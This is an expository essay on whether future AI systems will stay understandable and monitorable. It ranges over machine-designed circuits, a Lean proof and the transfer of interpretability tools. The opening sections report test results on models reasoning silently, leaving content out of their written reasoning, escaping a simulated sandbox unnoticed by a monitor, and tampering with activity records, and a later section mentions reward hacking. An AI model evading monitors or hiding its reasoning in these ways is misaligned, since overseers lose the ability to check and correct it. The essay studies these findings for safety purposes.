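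The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before release, was less confident that this would last. Its May 2026 report, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, drew on 25 expert interviews to set out ways that oversight could get worse. By December the institute had measurements, and *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated.

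A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), describes a test in which the institute gave models mathematics problems and did not let them write out any steps. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the earlier models had managed only problems that would take about 6 minutes. Both times are estimates, and models are unusually good at mathematics. But a monitor that checks written reasoning would have had nothing to check on any of these problems.

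Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they had difficulty sustaining this over tens of thousands of words. The institute did not measure how often they do this without being told. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they had information that they were being monitored.

If the text becomes less informative, a monitor can still check what the model does. The institute tested this too. It told models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 without its usual safeguards escaped unnoticed in 45% of its attempts, compared with under 15% for earlier models. This version of Mythos refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16%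 of all runs. The monitor caught nearly every escape that required the most complicated actions.

Nobody had to build the unreadable internal language of *AI 2027* to get this far. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) traces unwritten reasoning largely to better pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The usual measure of how well it does so is perplexity:

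perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 10% has a perplexity of 10, and raising that to 12.5% lowers the perplexity to 8. Models with lower perplexity reasoned better without writing anything down, and so did models with certain changes to their architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can make a model better at controlling what it writes. The study treats both abilities as imperfect stand-ins for how hard a model is to monitor, but it still concludes that monitoring through written reasoning will get harder as models become more intelligent.

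Developers pretrain models to lower perplexity. If they wanted to keep models dependent on written reasoning, they might therefore have to give up some of the ability they want from pretraining, or find another way to keep the reasoning readable. According to Mills (2026), in *AI models are becoming unknowable*, OpenAI says it did not intend for Astra to write out less of its reasoning. The Information had reported that a new technique for improving the model's performance may have made its thinking less transparent, which OpenAI disputes. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, expects monitoring to keep getting harder.

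Written reasoning can still reveal misbehavior. Some of OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with records of their own activity, and their reasoning showed it openly. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), UK AISI argues that monitoring still works best against misbehavior that is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning to carry out. That protection shrinks as models solve longer problems without writing out their reasoning, and the institute sees no sign of the trend reversing on its own. It also says that other methods cannot yet fully replace readable reasoning.

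### Does opacity today make a strange successor less of a change?

A familiar design does not guarantee readable details. A company could promise to keep every successor a transformer trained by gradient descent, and its engineers might still understand each one less well than the last. Astra's unwritten mathematics is a step toward this loss of understanding. The argument that an unrecognizable successor would be nothing new, since nobody understands today's models in detail, is therefore partly right.

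But opacity comes in degrees, and the argument treats it as all or nothing. Engineers who can't explain a transformer can still record its activations layer by layer, translate some of them into text, and read whatever reasoning the model writes down. These tools rely on features of the design. The one that revealed Claude Opus 4.6's unspoken suspicions, for example, is built from copies of the model itself. A successor from an unknown class might have none of these features, which would make it harder to study than a transformer even if both counted as opaque.

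The opacity of current networks also doesn't show that successors must be opaque. Nanda's network stopped being opaque once he had studied it, although the network itself hadn't changed. Whether a frontier model is essentially opaque to people, in Humphreys's sense, depends on how much detail an explanation needs. No person will ever follow every multiplication, but people may not need to, any more than meteorologists do.

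A method that nobody has explained may still be one that people already know. Nobody knew how the adding network worked until researchers looked inside it and found that it used trigonometry, on a problem that most people would solve by subtracting 113. A frontier model may contain many more familiar methods like this, and it may also contain some that no person has thought of, but researchers have explained too little of any such model to say how common either kind is.

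## Does an unfamiliar design have to be hard to understand?

Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West of the Swiss university EPFL think people are losing the ability to follow how AI systems design other AI systems. In an editorial in *Science*, they warned that this work takes place in counterintuitive, high-dimensional spaces beyond human comprehension, according to 刘 (2026, *《科学》：AI对人类的理解已开始超越人类对AI的理解*). But a strange search can end in a design that people can explain. Machines have produced strange designs in electronics and physics since the 1990s, and researchers have often spent months trying to work out how they work.

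Whether they succeeded depends on what counts as understanding. Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, borrow a test from the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks. Scientists understand something if they have a theory of it whose characteristic consequences they can recognize without exact calculations. An engineer who understands a bridge can say where it will sag under a truck before she calculates it. If she has to simulate every case, she can predict the bridge's behavior but doesn't understand it by this test.

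### Circuits that no engineer would have drawn

In 1996 Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex used an evolutionary search on a real chip to design a circuit for telling a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes a chip made of small logic cells whose functions and connections software can change. Thompson used 100 cells, and their settings took up 1,800 bits. Many people thought the task was impossible. The circuit had no clock to time the tones, and each cell reacted within 5 nanoseconds, while even the faster tone took about 100,000 nanoseconds to repeat.

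The search started with 50 random settings. It loaded each one onto the chip, measured the output for five seconds, and bred the next 50 mostly from the better ones, with a few random changes. Partway through, the output was a jumble of waveforms that Thompson said would look absurd to a digital designer. By about generation 4,100, the circuit worked perfectly. The experiment took two to three weeks.

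To find out which cells mattered, Thompson then fixed their outputs at constant values and kept each change that did no harm. This left only 32 cells, some of which had no connected path to the circuit's output. Fixing one of these still disrupted the circuit badly. Thompson could only guess that such cells affected their neighbors through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling. The circuit also worked reliably only across the 10°C range in which it had evolved, and its score fell by about 7% when he moved it to another part of the same chip. Another 100 generations of evolution there restored perfect performance.

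The circuit was hard to explain even though it had only 32 working parts. Engineers normally divide a system into parts, limit how the parts can affect each other, and work out each part separately. Thompson's search scored only the circuit's output, so it had no such limits. He pointed out that a person designing such a circuit on paper would have to consider the physics of every piece of metal and silicon in it at once.

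Researchers led by Kaushik Sengupta at Princeton met a similar problem with wireless chips in 2024. These chips guide radio waves with metal structures, which engineers usually build from regular shapes such as coils and straight lines. Sengupta's group divided the area into small squares, each of which could be metal or empty. Even a grid of 16 by 16 squares allows 2²⁵⁶ patterns, or about 10⁷⁷. The group trained a neural network to predict how a pattern would handle radio waves, which is much faster than simulating it. They then used the network to search for patterns with the behavior they wanted. The search took minutes, and the resulting structures looked random. Sengupta said that people can't really understand them but that they can work better than conventional ones. Some of the AI's designs don't work at all, so engineers still have to check them.

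The physics of these structures has been known for over a century, and an engineer can calculate how any pattern will behave. But she can't say what a particular square is for, because the effect depends on all the squares together.

### Detectors and a quantum experiment

Gravitational waves slightly stretch and squeeze space. The LIGO detectors measure this by comparing laser light sent along two arms, each 4 kilometers long. *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (Krenn, Drori and Adhikari, 2023) describes a search for better layouts. The search began with a grid of mirrors and beam splitters. The smallest version of the grid had up to 187 adjustable numbers, such as the distances between parts and how much light each mirror lets through. Making a mirror fully transparent in effect removes it, so a program could change the layout by adjusting numbers a little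 at a time, much as training adjusts a neural network.

After about 1.5 million processor hours, they had 50 designs that beat Voyager, a planned upgrade of LIGO, even when they tuned Voyager's settings for the same purpose. All of these gains are in simulation. The best design for studying what happens after two neutron stars merge was on average 4.1 times as sensitive as Voyager. It could detect mergers 4.1 times as far away, and because volume grows with the cube of distance, it could observe roughly 69 times as many (4.1³ ≈ 69).

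In Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work*, LIGO physicist Rana Adhikari describes the AI's first detector designs as a mess that looked like "alien things". The team wrote a program that pushed each mirror towards fully transparent or fully reflective and kept the change if the detector lost little sensitivity. They simplified three of the designs further by hand. They gave up half of the neutron-star detector's sensitivity to get a simpler layout.

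One design sent the light around an extra three-kilometer ring before it reached the sensor. After months of work, the team realized that this unfamiliar design probably reduced quantum noise with a method that Russian physicists had worked out decades earlier but nobody had tried in an experiment.

It isn't clear how much of the rest they understood. In 2023 Krenn and colleagues wrote that they had worked out the principles behind several designs. In 2026 Krenn and Champion wrote that after half a year of analysis, the team could calculate what the designs did but "failed to understand why they worked". The 2026 essay doesn't mention the 2023 claim, but perhaps the team could identify the parts of the three simplified designs without finding an overall explanation.

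Krenn's group had more success with entanglement swapping, which makes two photons share a quantum state although they have never interacted. Anton Zeilinger and colleagues had proposed a way to do this in 1993. When Krenn's student Sören Arlt had a program search for the best method, it produced a layout that Quanta Magazine calls "unrecognizable". Krenn was convinced it was wrong. But the layout used an idea from a separate area of research, the interference of several photons, and was simpler than Zeilinger's. A mathematical analysis confirmed that it should work, and in December 2024 a team at Nanjing University reported that it did.

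The program represents an experiment as a graph, a set of points joined by lines, and removes every line the experiment can do without. Krenn's group chose this form so that people could learn from the results. They had needed weeks to understand what an earlier program found, but they can usually see at once why a pruned graph works. So how easily people can understand a design depends partly on the form the program has to express it in, which people choose before the search begins.

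Krenn still expects computers to produce solutions in physics that no physicist can understand, probably in the near future. He calls this the "dystopia of future science" and finds it unacceptable because physicists want to explain everything from first principles, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026). But he doesn't think the situation is hopeless, because other programs might break such a solution into manageable pieces.

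Been Kim of Google DeepMind has tested whether people can learn concepts directly from an AI. She and her colleagues looked for concepts in the activations of AlphaZero, a program that had learned chess by playing against itself. They kept those that were rare in human games and that another AI could learn. Then they gave four grandmasters puzzles based on these concepts and showed them AlphaZero's solutions, with no explanation in words. All four did better on new puzzles afterwards. Their comments suggested that they had grasped some of the concepts, but it's hard to tell how completely, and with only four players, some of the improvement may have come from practice. Science also has no obvious equivalent of a chess puzzle, and a physicist who could solve such puzzles but not explain her answers would have trouble convincing her colleagues.

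### Four combinations

Here are the machine-made designs, alongside some more ordinary systems:

| | People can explain how it works | People mostly can't explain how it works |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar design** | LIGO's present detectors; weather-forecasting programs | Large transformers, in the details that training produced |
| **Unfamiliar design** | The new entanglement-swapping experiment | Thompson's circuit; Princeton's wireless structures; some of the gravitational-wave detectors |

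Every box has an example in it, so neither property implies the other. They may still tend to occur together, since these are famous cases and nobody has counted how many machine-made designs fall in each box. But in the two circuits, something other than novelty made the design hard to explain. Thompson's circuit used physical effects that don't appear on a circuit diagram, and in the wireless structures, what each square does depends on all the others. An ordinary transformer is similar to the wireless structures, because one activation can depend on thousands of weights.

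A design can also change boxes, as the detector with the extra ring at least partly did after months of study.

### A proof that is certain but unexplained

People can also be sure that something is right without understanding it. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, says that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. The zeta function encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge published a four-page announcement but no paper (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Only one of its roughly 175,000 files contained any comments, according to Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*.

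On the day of the release, two independently written checking programs accepted the full proof, as Sutherland recorded in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The next day, the maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They had confirmed that the statement was the real Riemann hypothesis, that the code compiled and proved exactly that statement, and that several checkers accepted every step.

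Nobody had to follow the argument to check the proof. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an online map of the code, shows that two short files state the whole claim and the rest contain the proof. Experts had already examined the statement of the hypothesis in Lean's library. Reading the other files at one line per second would take about 4,800 hours, or well over two years of full-time work, and the reader might still not understand them. Five days after the release, Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) reported that the proof still lacked a complete explanation for human readers.

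Volunteers tried to shrink it and found that the final argument used only 6.6% of the code. The rest built up the mathematics that argument needed, much of it new to Lean. Deleting unused code removed at most 8%, and the shortened version never compiled. Then Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, rewrote the proof in 76,000 lines. An ordinary computer can check this version in an hour or two, while the original took 21 hours on a powerful server. Jay estimates that it corresponds to just under 1,300 pages of written mathematics.

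The same team also released a version for human readers, with documentation and a guide to its structure. It has about 300,000 lines of code, four times as many as the compact one. Mathematicians will probably learn more from the longer version, because cutting a proof to its minimum also removes things that help a reader.

### Why an AI has no theorem to check

Lean could check the proof because the Riemann hypothesis has an exact statement. The claim that an AI pursues the aims its developers intend has no such statement, because the developers can't write all their aims as a formula and would also have to describe the world in which the AI will act. They can state narrower properties exactly, for example that a slight change in brightness never changes how a network classifies a certain picture. Researchers have proved properties like this for fairly small networks, but proving many of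 them would not show that an AI is aligned.

The search for gravitational-wave detectors used an exact formula for sensitivity, but it still produced bad designs that scored well. When the simulator measured sensitivity at too few frequencies, the search returned detectors that were extremely sensitive at exactly those frequencies. Krenn and colleagues later found that noise from heat, which they had left out of the optimization, would be unacceptable in their simplified designs. They raised the minimum distance between mirrors from 10 centimeters to 5 meters and optimized the designs again. They could catch both mistakes without fully understanding the designs because they knew what a good detector needs to do. Inspecting a successor AI would be harder, since nobody has a comparably complete account of what good behavior requires.

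An exact statement also makes rewriting safe. Sernau's team could change almost every line of the proof because Lean would have rejected any mistake. Someone who rewrote a neural network as a readable program would need to know that the program did the same thing as the network. For the small network that learned to add on a 113-hour clock, she could try all 12,769 pairs of numbers. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token inputs, so she could test only a tiny sample.

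### Turning networks into readable programs

Researchers have automatically rewritten some very small networks as Python programs. In 2024 Eric Michaud, Max Tegmark and colleagues at MIT tried this on 62 simple tasks, such as adding binary numbers. For each task, their method, MIPS, trained a small recurrent network. It then looked for a pattern in the values in the network's memory, matched those values to whole numbers or bits, searched for a formula for how they changed, and wrote the result as a program.

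For binary addition, the memory only has to hold c, which is 1 if there is a one to carry and 0 if there isn't. With the next two digits a and b, the program is

output = (a + b + c) mod 2
new c = 1 if a + b + c ≥ 2, otherwise 0

MIPS recovered a correct program for 32 of the 62 tasks. GPT-4 wrote correct programs for 30 of them, but MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 didn't. MIPS works when a network's memory settles into a few distinct values that follow a short rule. A language model has far more activations, and it isn't clear that most of what they represent follows a short rule.

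OpenAI tried building networks that would be readable from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in each part of the network to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. This left each neuron with only a few connections for a researcher to trace.

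They tested the models on 20 simple tasks and removed as much of the network as they could while keeping the answers accurate. The circuits that remained were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. One circuit, which closes quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark, had just nine connections. One of its neurons detects quotation marks, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention layer then uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where the model predicts the closing mark.

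Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far. Suppose each opening bracket counts as 1 and every other token as 0. After 20 tokens, a simple list with one opening bracket averages 0.05, and a nested list with two averages 0.10. But after 40 tokens, the nested list also averages 0.05, so the model should mistake it for a simple one. Gao and colleagues tested long nested lists and found that the model did make this mistake, as did ordinary models of similar ability. The explanation passes de Regt and Dieks's test because the researchers used it to predict a failure before they observed it.

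The team spent about a researcher-day on each of the three circuits they explained, which they had chosen because the circuits looked simple. Computing power is a bigger obstacle, because a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much as an ordinary model of the same ability, both to train and to run. If an ordinary model cost $10 million to train, the sparse one would cost between $1 billion and $10 billion. The team had not been able to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they concluded that the method would never produce a readable frontier model. They hoped instead to build readable models up to about the level of GPT-3, from 2020, and use them to learn what to look for in larger ones.

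Later work supports the basic idea. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse models can be explained individually, which isn't true of ordinary models. But Gao and colleagues warn that their circuits for complex behavior would be extremely large even on optimistic assumptions, and that capable models may do some things in ways that have no simple description.

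### Is readable code enough?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, argued against building systems that nobody understands in December 2008, before neural networks dominated the field. His essay "Artificial Mysterious Intelligence" recounts a conversation with a man who admired neural networks because they solved problems and nobody knew how. Yudkowsky answered that this ignorance is a fact about the observer, so it can't be what makes the network good. He also argued that even if people could build an AI without understanding it, they would have no grounds to expect it to do anything good.

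He also thought that people who don't understand intelligence would have great difficulty building it. A commenter on *[SEQ RERUN] Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, a later repost of the essay, objected that machine learning routinely produces algorithms that nobody understands and that outperform the alternatives. The commenter was right. The Montgolfier brothers flew a hot-air balloon in 1783 while believing that smoke held it up, and AI developers have likewise made a lot of progress by trial and error.

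That success doesn't resolve Yudkowsky's point about safety. The Montgolfiers' theory was good enough to get a balloon off the ground, but it would have misled them about when the balloon would come down. Similarly, developers who have watched a model behave well in many tests may have no explanation that would let them foresee a failure in an untested situation.

One response is to have an AI write its successor as readable code, as Agent-4 partly does with Agent-5 in *AI 2027*. But the code might be too long for anyone to follow. If each line replaced 1,000 of DeepSeek-V3's weights, the program would have 671 million lines, and reading it at a line per second for 2,000 hours a year would take someone 93 years. If a rewrite then shortened the program by 99.56%, as Sernau's team did with the Riemann proof, the same person could finish in about five months. Nobody knows whether a network's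 contents would shrink that much. A language model contains an enormous number of separate facts, and an equivalent program would have to store them somewhere.

Length matters less if the parts are independent. An encyclopedia is long, but a reader can understand one article without the others. Thompson's circuit used only 32 cells, but it was hard to explain because the cells affected each other in ways he couldn't trace. Among 32 parts there are 496 pairs that might interact, and among a million there are about 500 billion. Strict limits on how a successor's parts can interact would therefore help an engineer follow its code more than having fewer lines to read. Developers could require such limits, as engineers do in ordinary circuits, but that would rule out some designs, possibly including the most capable ones.

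## Which alignment methods depend on how the AI is built?

Developers who want to understand a successor can restrict its design, but they can't count on every company, or every AI, to accept the restrictions. Alignment researchers therefore want methods that would also work on designs they didn't choose. Whether a current method would do so depends on what it assumes about the AI.

### Working on the familiar case first

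In 2016 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described prosaic artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do what people do but that developers build without any new ideas about how intelligence works. He thought researchers should work on aligning this kind of AI first. They could start immediately because the ingredients already existed. He thought waiting wouldn't help much, since having the finished system would speed up their work without showing them how to align it. And if powerful AI arrived soon, it would more likely be prosaic, because developers would have had little time to find new ideas. Christiano put the chance of prosaic AGI at more than 10%. He expected the research to be useful even if AGI turned out differently, because that AGI would probably share many techniques with the prosaic kind.

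Since the definition concerns ideas, a system with new hardware or a new architecture, such as a Mamba model on an optical chip, can still be prosaic. Christiano thought the alignment proposals of the time depended only weakly on such details. He also put a limit on how much researchers could lose by not knowing them. Suppose every possible design needs a completely different alignment method, and the most likely design has probability p. Researchers who prepare only for that design have a chance p of doing useful work, so knowing the design in advance would make them at most 1/p times as productive, or four times if p is 25%.

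The limit is less reassuring for a design that nobody recognizes. If the most likely design researchers can think of has a 1% chance of being built, knowing the actual design in advance might make them 100 times as productive. Alignment methods have also become more specific since 2016, when nobody knew how to turn the proposals Christiano had in mind into code. Researchers now use methods that require a model to have reasoning they can read or activations they can record.

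### What each method assumes

Behavioural tests depend least on how an AI is built. An evaluator puts the AI in a situation and watches what it does, which works on anything that takes inputs and acts. But she has to assume it will behave the same way in use. That may be false if the AI recognizes the test, or if, unlike present models, it keeps learning afterwards and gradually becomes a different system from the one she tested.

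Training on feedback rewards the outputs that people or other AIs rate highly. It requires a judge who can recognize good outputs and a learning algorithm that turns the ratings into the intended motives. Christiano illustrated how this can fail with an automated company that learns to maximize profit. Its owners can measure profit easily, but they can't write down everything they want as a reward. A researcher commenting on his post objected that reward changes how an AI thinks without necessarily becoming its goal, so well-chosen rewards might produce an AI that wants what people want. Christiano answered that nobody knows how to choose them. On either view, the effect of a reward depends on the learning algorithm, so experience with one algorithm may be a poor guide to another.

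Reading an AI's written reasoning works only if the AI does much of its thinking in text people can follow. This is already becoming less true of familiar models.

A probe is a small formula that looks for one fact in a network's activations, for example whether the network represents a statement as true:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the list of activations, p is the estimated probability that the statement is true, and researchers fit w and b to examples whose answers they know. If h = (2, 1), w = (1.5, −1) and b = 0, then w·h + b = 2 and p = 1/(1 + e⁻²) ≈ 0.88. The method needs activations that researchers can record, examples with known answers, and a fact that can be read from a weighted sum of the activations. It doesn't require anyone to understand how the network uses the fact.

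Decomposition into features looks for all the concepts at once. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds h from a long list of features:

f_i = max(0, w_i·h + b_i)
h ≈ Σ f_i d_i

Each feature i adds its pattern d_i, scaled by its strength f_i, to the total. Training penalizes active features, so only a few have strengths above zero for any input. A researcher reads the texts that activate a feature and tries to name it. She has to assume that a few features at a time account for the activations, and that people have words for them.

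Arguments about how training generalizes can be made without access to the network, but they depend heavily on how the network learned. For example, Byrnes argues that imitation keeps language models decent. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* discusses a more pessimistic argument, that contemporary machine learning gives AIs a tangle of alien drives that happen to earn reward in training but could cause a catastrophe in other situations. A new learning algorithm could undermine both arguments.

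| Method | New hardware | New learning algorithm | New architecture | Opaque details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural tests | Work, but evaluators must test each mortal device separately | Work, but may predict less, especially if the AI keeps learning | Work, but may predict less | Work, but don't explain the behavior |
| Training on feedback | Works, but developers must train each mortal device separately | May produce different motives | Probably works | Works, but nobody can check what the AI learned |
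| Reading written reasoning | Works | Fails if training makes the text misleading | Fails if the AI stops reasoning in text | Fails if the AI does its important reasoning silently |
| Probes | Work if researchers can record activations | Researchers must fit new ones | Researchers must fit new ones and find where to apply them | Work without explaining the AI |
| Decomposition into features | Works if researchers can record activations | Researchers must repeat it | Researchers must repeat it, and may need to include new parts, such as a memory | Helps only if people can name the features |
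| Arguments about generalization | Mostly hold | May lose their premises | May need revision | Hold if the premises do, but are hard to check |

No single change breaks every method. New hardware does little harm to the methods unless it is mortal, while a new learning algorithm mostly affects what researchers can conclude from methods that still run. These entries follow from what each method needs, but experiments have so far tested mainly the architecture column.

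### The case that most research would carry over

In a 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, Tim Hua argued that much alignment research on language models would apply directly to other kinds of AI. He planned to work on language models and wanted to check that the work would keep its value. He defined a language model by its training, so a Mamba model trained by gradient descent in the same stages as today's transformers would count. His examples of other AIs included hybrids that get much of their ability from a symbolic part, AIs that learn to pursue goals before they know much about the world, and AIs that a language model builds by adjusting their weights and modules directly.

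Hua expects behavioural tests and the software that runs them to carry over to other AIs without modification. He also expects decomposition into features to work, for three reasons. No single task needs everything a general AI knows, so most of its knowledge should be inactive at any moment. People can follow a few active parts more easily than thousands. And different AIs may represent the world in similar ways, in which case researchers could translate an unfamiliar AI's features into those of a language model they have already studied. He is less sure about steering, which means adding numbers to a model's activations to change its behaviour. He thinks it might work on other AIs but has no principled reason to expect it.

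An experiment may be reusable on a new kind of AI even when its findings don't carry over. For example, researchers have trained language models on tasks with loopholes and studied what else the models learned from exploiting them. They could give the same tasks to the new AI.

Hua makes two main exceptions. Research on written reasoning is useless if the AI has no visible reasoning. Another kind of AI might also generalize differently, so repeating an experiment on it would reveal less about how it behaves elsewhere. For example, a personality test that reliably detects flattery in language models might predict nothing about another AI. Researchers also sometimes train a bad habit into a model to study it, and in a new kind of AI the trained habit might differ more from one that arose naturally.

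One commenter wrote that much alignment research assumes only that the AI learns, and that much work on AI control, which tries to contain an AI that may be misaligned, assumes only that the AI is a program running on a computer. Another pointed out that developers could add new kinds of layers to a transformer and gradually remove the old ones, so there might be no clear moment when the model stopped being a transformer.

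### The case for new methods

Taylor et al. (2016), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, set a stricter condition. They wanted methods to work on systems much more capable than existing ones, so a method couldn't depend on the AI's ignorance of something it could discover or its failure to think of some strategy. For example, removing everything a model knows about bombs might make a weak model safe, but a stronger one could work out the chemistry again. This objection is about capability, so it applies just as much to a more capable transformer, and keeping a familiar design wouldn't answer it.

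Other objections do concern the design. *The LLM Paradigm Is Well-Suited For Alignment* lists reasons to think the field was lucky to get language models. They learn to talk, and absorb human knowledge and values, long before they are capable enough to take over, so developers can talk to them during alignment. The essay is optimistic, but another design might lack these advantages. An AI that learned to pursue goals first could become dangerous before it knew much about what people value. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes likewise argues that future AIs will need new technical ideas.

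Anthropic research from November 2025 found that steps to reduce reward hacking (exploiting loopholes to earn reward) in a language model also reduced deception and sabotage. An OpenAI employee concluded that people should take the possibility of solving alignment much more seriously. *Will LLM alignment scale to general AI alignment?* (2025) welcomes the result but is less optimistic about what it implies. The experiment would probably carry over to another kind of AI, as Hua argues, but the link between reward hacking and sabotage might not. If language models learned from human text that cheats also tend to lie, an AI that learned from something else might not make that connection.

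Researchers could find out which methods depend on the AI's design by repeating the experiment, if they had time. Hua assumes that the new AI would be at least as capable as today's models but not wildly superhuman, and that developers could train it to do specific things. Someone who expects the first version to be far more capable could agree with him about every method and still think the results would come too late.

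### Interpretability tools on other architectures

Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, took three tools that researchers had developed on transformers and applied them to Mamba and RWKV, another recurrent architecture. The first was steering. They averaged a model's activations over answers that showed some behavior, did the same for answers that didn't, and added a multiple m of the difference while the model ran:

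v = average h (with the behavior) − average h (without it)
h ← h + m × v

In models of about 3 billion parameters, steering changed the probability of a behavior by at most 0.15 in Mamba and 0.2 in a transformer with similar training data. It had very little effect on flattery in either model. Steering worked about as well on Mamba as on the transformer, although Hua saw no principled reason to expect it to transfer. Paulo and colleagues could also steer the recurrent models by changing their fixed-size memory.

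The second tool, the tuned lens, estimates what a model would predict if it stopped at an early layer. In all the designs, the predictions improved layer by layer. The tool works because each layer adds its result to a running total, and recurrent models do this too.

For the third, they trained models to answer wrongly whenever the name Bob appeared in a question and correctly when Alice appeared. They then fitted probes on easy Alice questions and applied them to hard Bob questions, to see if the activations still revealed the right answer. The score is the chance that a probe ranks a random true case above a random false one, so guessing would score 0.5. The best type of probe averaged 0.78 on Mamba and 0.75 on the transformer. On Mamba, it scored 0.98 for questions about a text's sentiment but 0.49 for modular addition, which Mamba could barely do even with Alice in the question. A related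 method that flags unusual activations worked slightly worse on Mamba than on the transformer.

In *Towards Universality* (2024), Wang, Ge and colleagues tested whether the models use the same internal mechanisms, which Paulo and colleagues didn't do. They trained sparse autoencoders on a Mamba model and on Pythia, a transformer of similar size. For each Pythia feature, they looked for the Mamba feature whose activity correlated most strongly with it over a million tokens. They also compared Pythia with a second Pythia trained from a different random start, and compared two autoencoders trained separately on the same Pythia.

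| Pythia compared with | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Itself, using a second autoencoder | 0.81 |
| A second Pythia | 0.76 |
| Mamba | 0.74 |

Changing the architecture therefore lowered the score by only 0.02 more than changing the random start did. The near-perfect matches were mostly simple features, such as one that responds to a single word or punctuation mark. More complex features usually scored between 0.3 and 0.8.

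Individual neurons showed almost no match between the two architectures. If Cammarata is right that neurons are easier to interpret than researchers had thought, a researcher might be able to interpret a successor's neurons one by one, but her list of neurons from a transformer wouldn't help her interpret them.

Wang and colleagues also studied a mechanism for completing repeated phrases. If "Ada Lovelace" appears in a text and "Ada" appears again later, a transformer can find the earlier "Ada" and predict "Lovelace". Mamba has a similar mechanism, but it often stores information about a token one position late, while processing the next token. Someone who expected Mamba to work exactly like a transformer would look for the information in the wrong place.

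A later study, *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026), uses a sparse autoencoder to study Mamba and tests steering on five other state-space models, keeping each model's settings the same across tasks. In *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers via Sparse Autoencoders*, Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026) report that 99.98% of a Mamba model's features match a feature in a smaller Pythia model. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because they counted a match when the tokens that activated both features made up more than 35% of the tokens that activated either, and no pair exceeded 41%. They also chose the threshold after seeing the results and had no random baseline. Two unrelated features that each fire on half of all tokens would score 33% by chance, while two that each fire on 1% would score about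 0.5%, so the result is hard to interpret without knowing how often the features fire.

An engineer who already understood a transformer fairly well would mainly want to know how its successor differs. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes a tool for this. It resembles a sparse autoencoder but learns from two models at once, and it separates the features they share from those only one of them has. She could begin with the features found only in the successor. The tool still needs recorded activations from both models, and she would have to work out what the new features mean.

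All these recurrent models kept the features that the tools need: they have activations in layers, predict text one token at a time and learn by gradient descent. The experiments are good evidence that interpretability doesn't depend on attention, but they can't show how the tools would perform on a successor that lacked these features.

### Do different networks learn the same things?

Hua's third reason for expecting transfer was that different AIs may represent the world in similar ways. Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed a strong version of this idea in 2024, the Platonic representation hypothesis. They suggested that as networks improve, their representations (the activations they produce for given inputs) converge toward a shared statistical model of reality, even when one network is trained only on images and another only on text.

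*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) gives evidence from models that turn each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Two models usually give the same text different lists. The paper's method, vec2vec, learns to translate one model's embeddings into another's without any examples of the same text in both. This can work if the two models' embeddings, treated as points in space, form similar shapes, much as someone could line up two unlabelled maps of the same cities even if one were upside down. In one test with groups of 8,192 texts, 99% of translations were closest to the embedding of the right text. The right text's average rank was 1.19, compared with about 4,169 for a naive baseline that did no better than chance. The training and test texts came from the same collection.

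If a successor's activations were structured like a language model's, researchers might be able to translate them and apply what they already know about language models. But a language model's activations represent text that people wrote. A successor might have thoughts with no counterpart in a language model, and a translator could return the nearest familiar thought instead.

Broader evidence for the hypothesis was partly an artifact of measurement. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger networks can look more alike by chance. When a network has many activations and researchers compare it on few inputs, some common measures find similarity even in random numbers. Researchers also often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match, so deeper networks are more likely to get a high score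 by chance.

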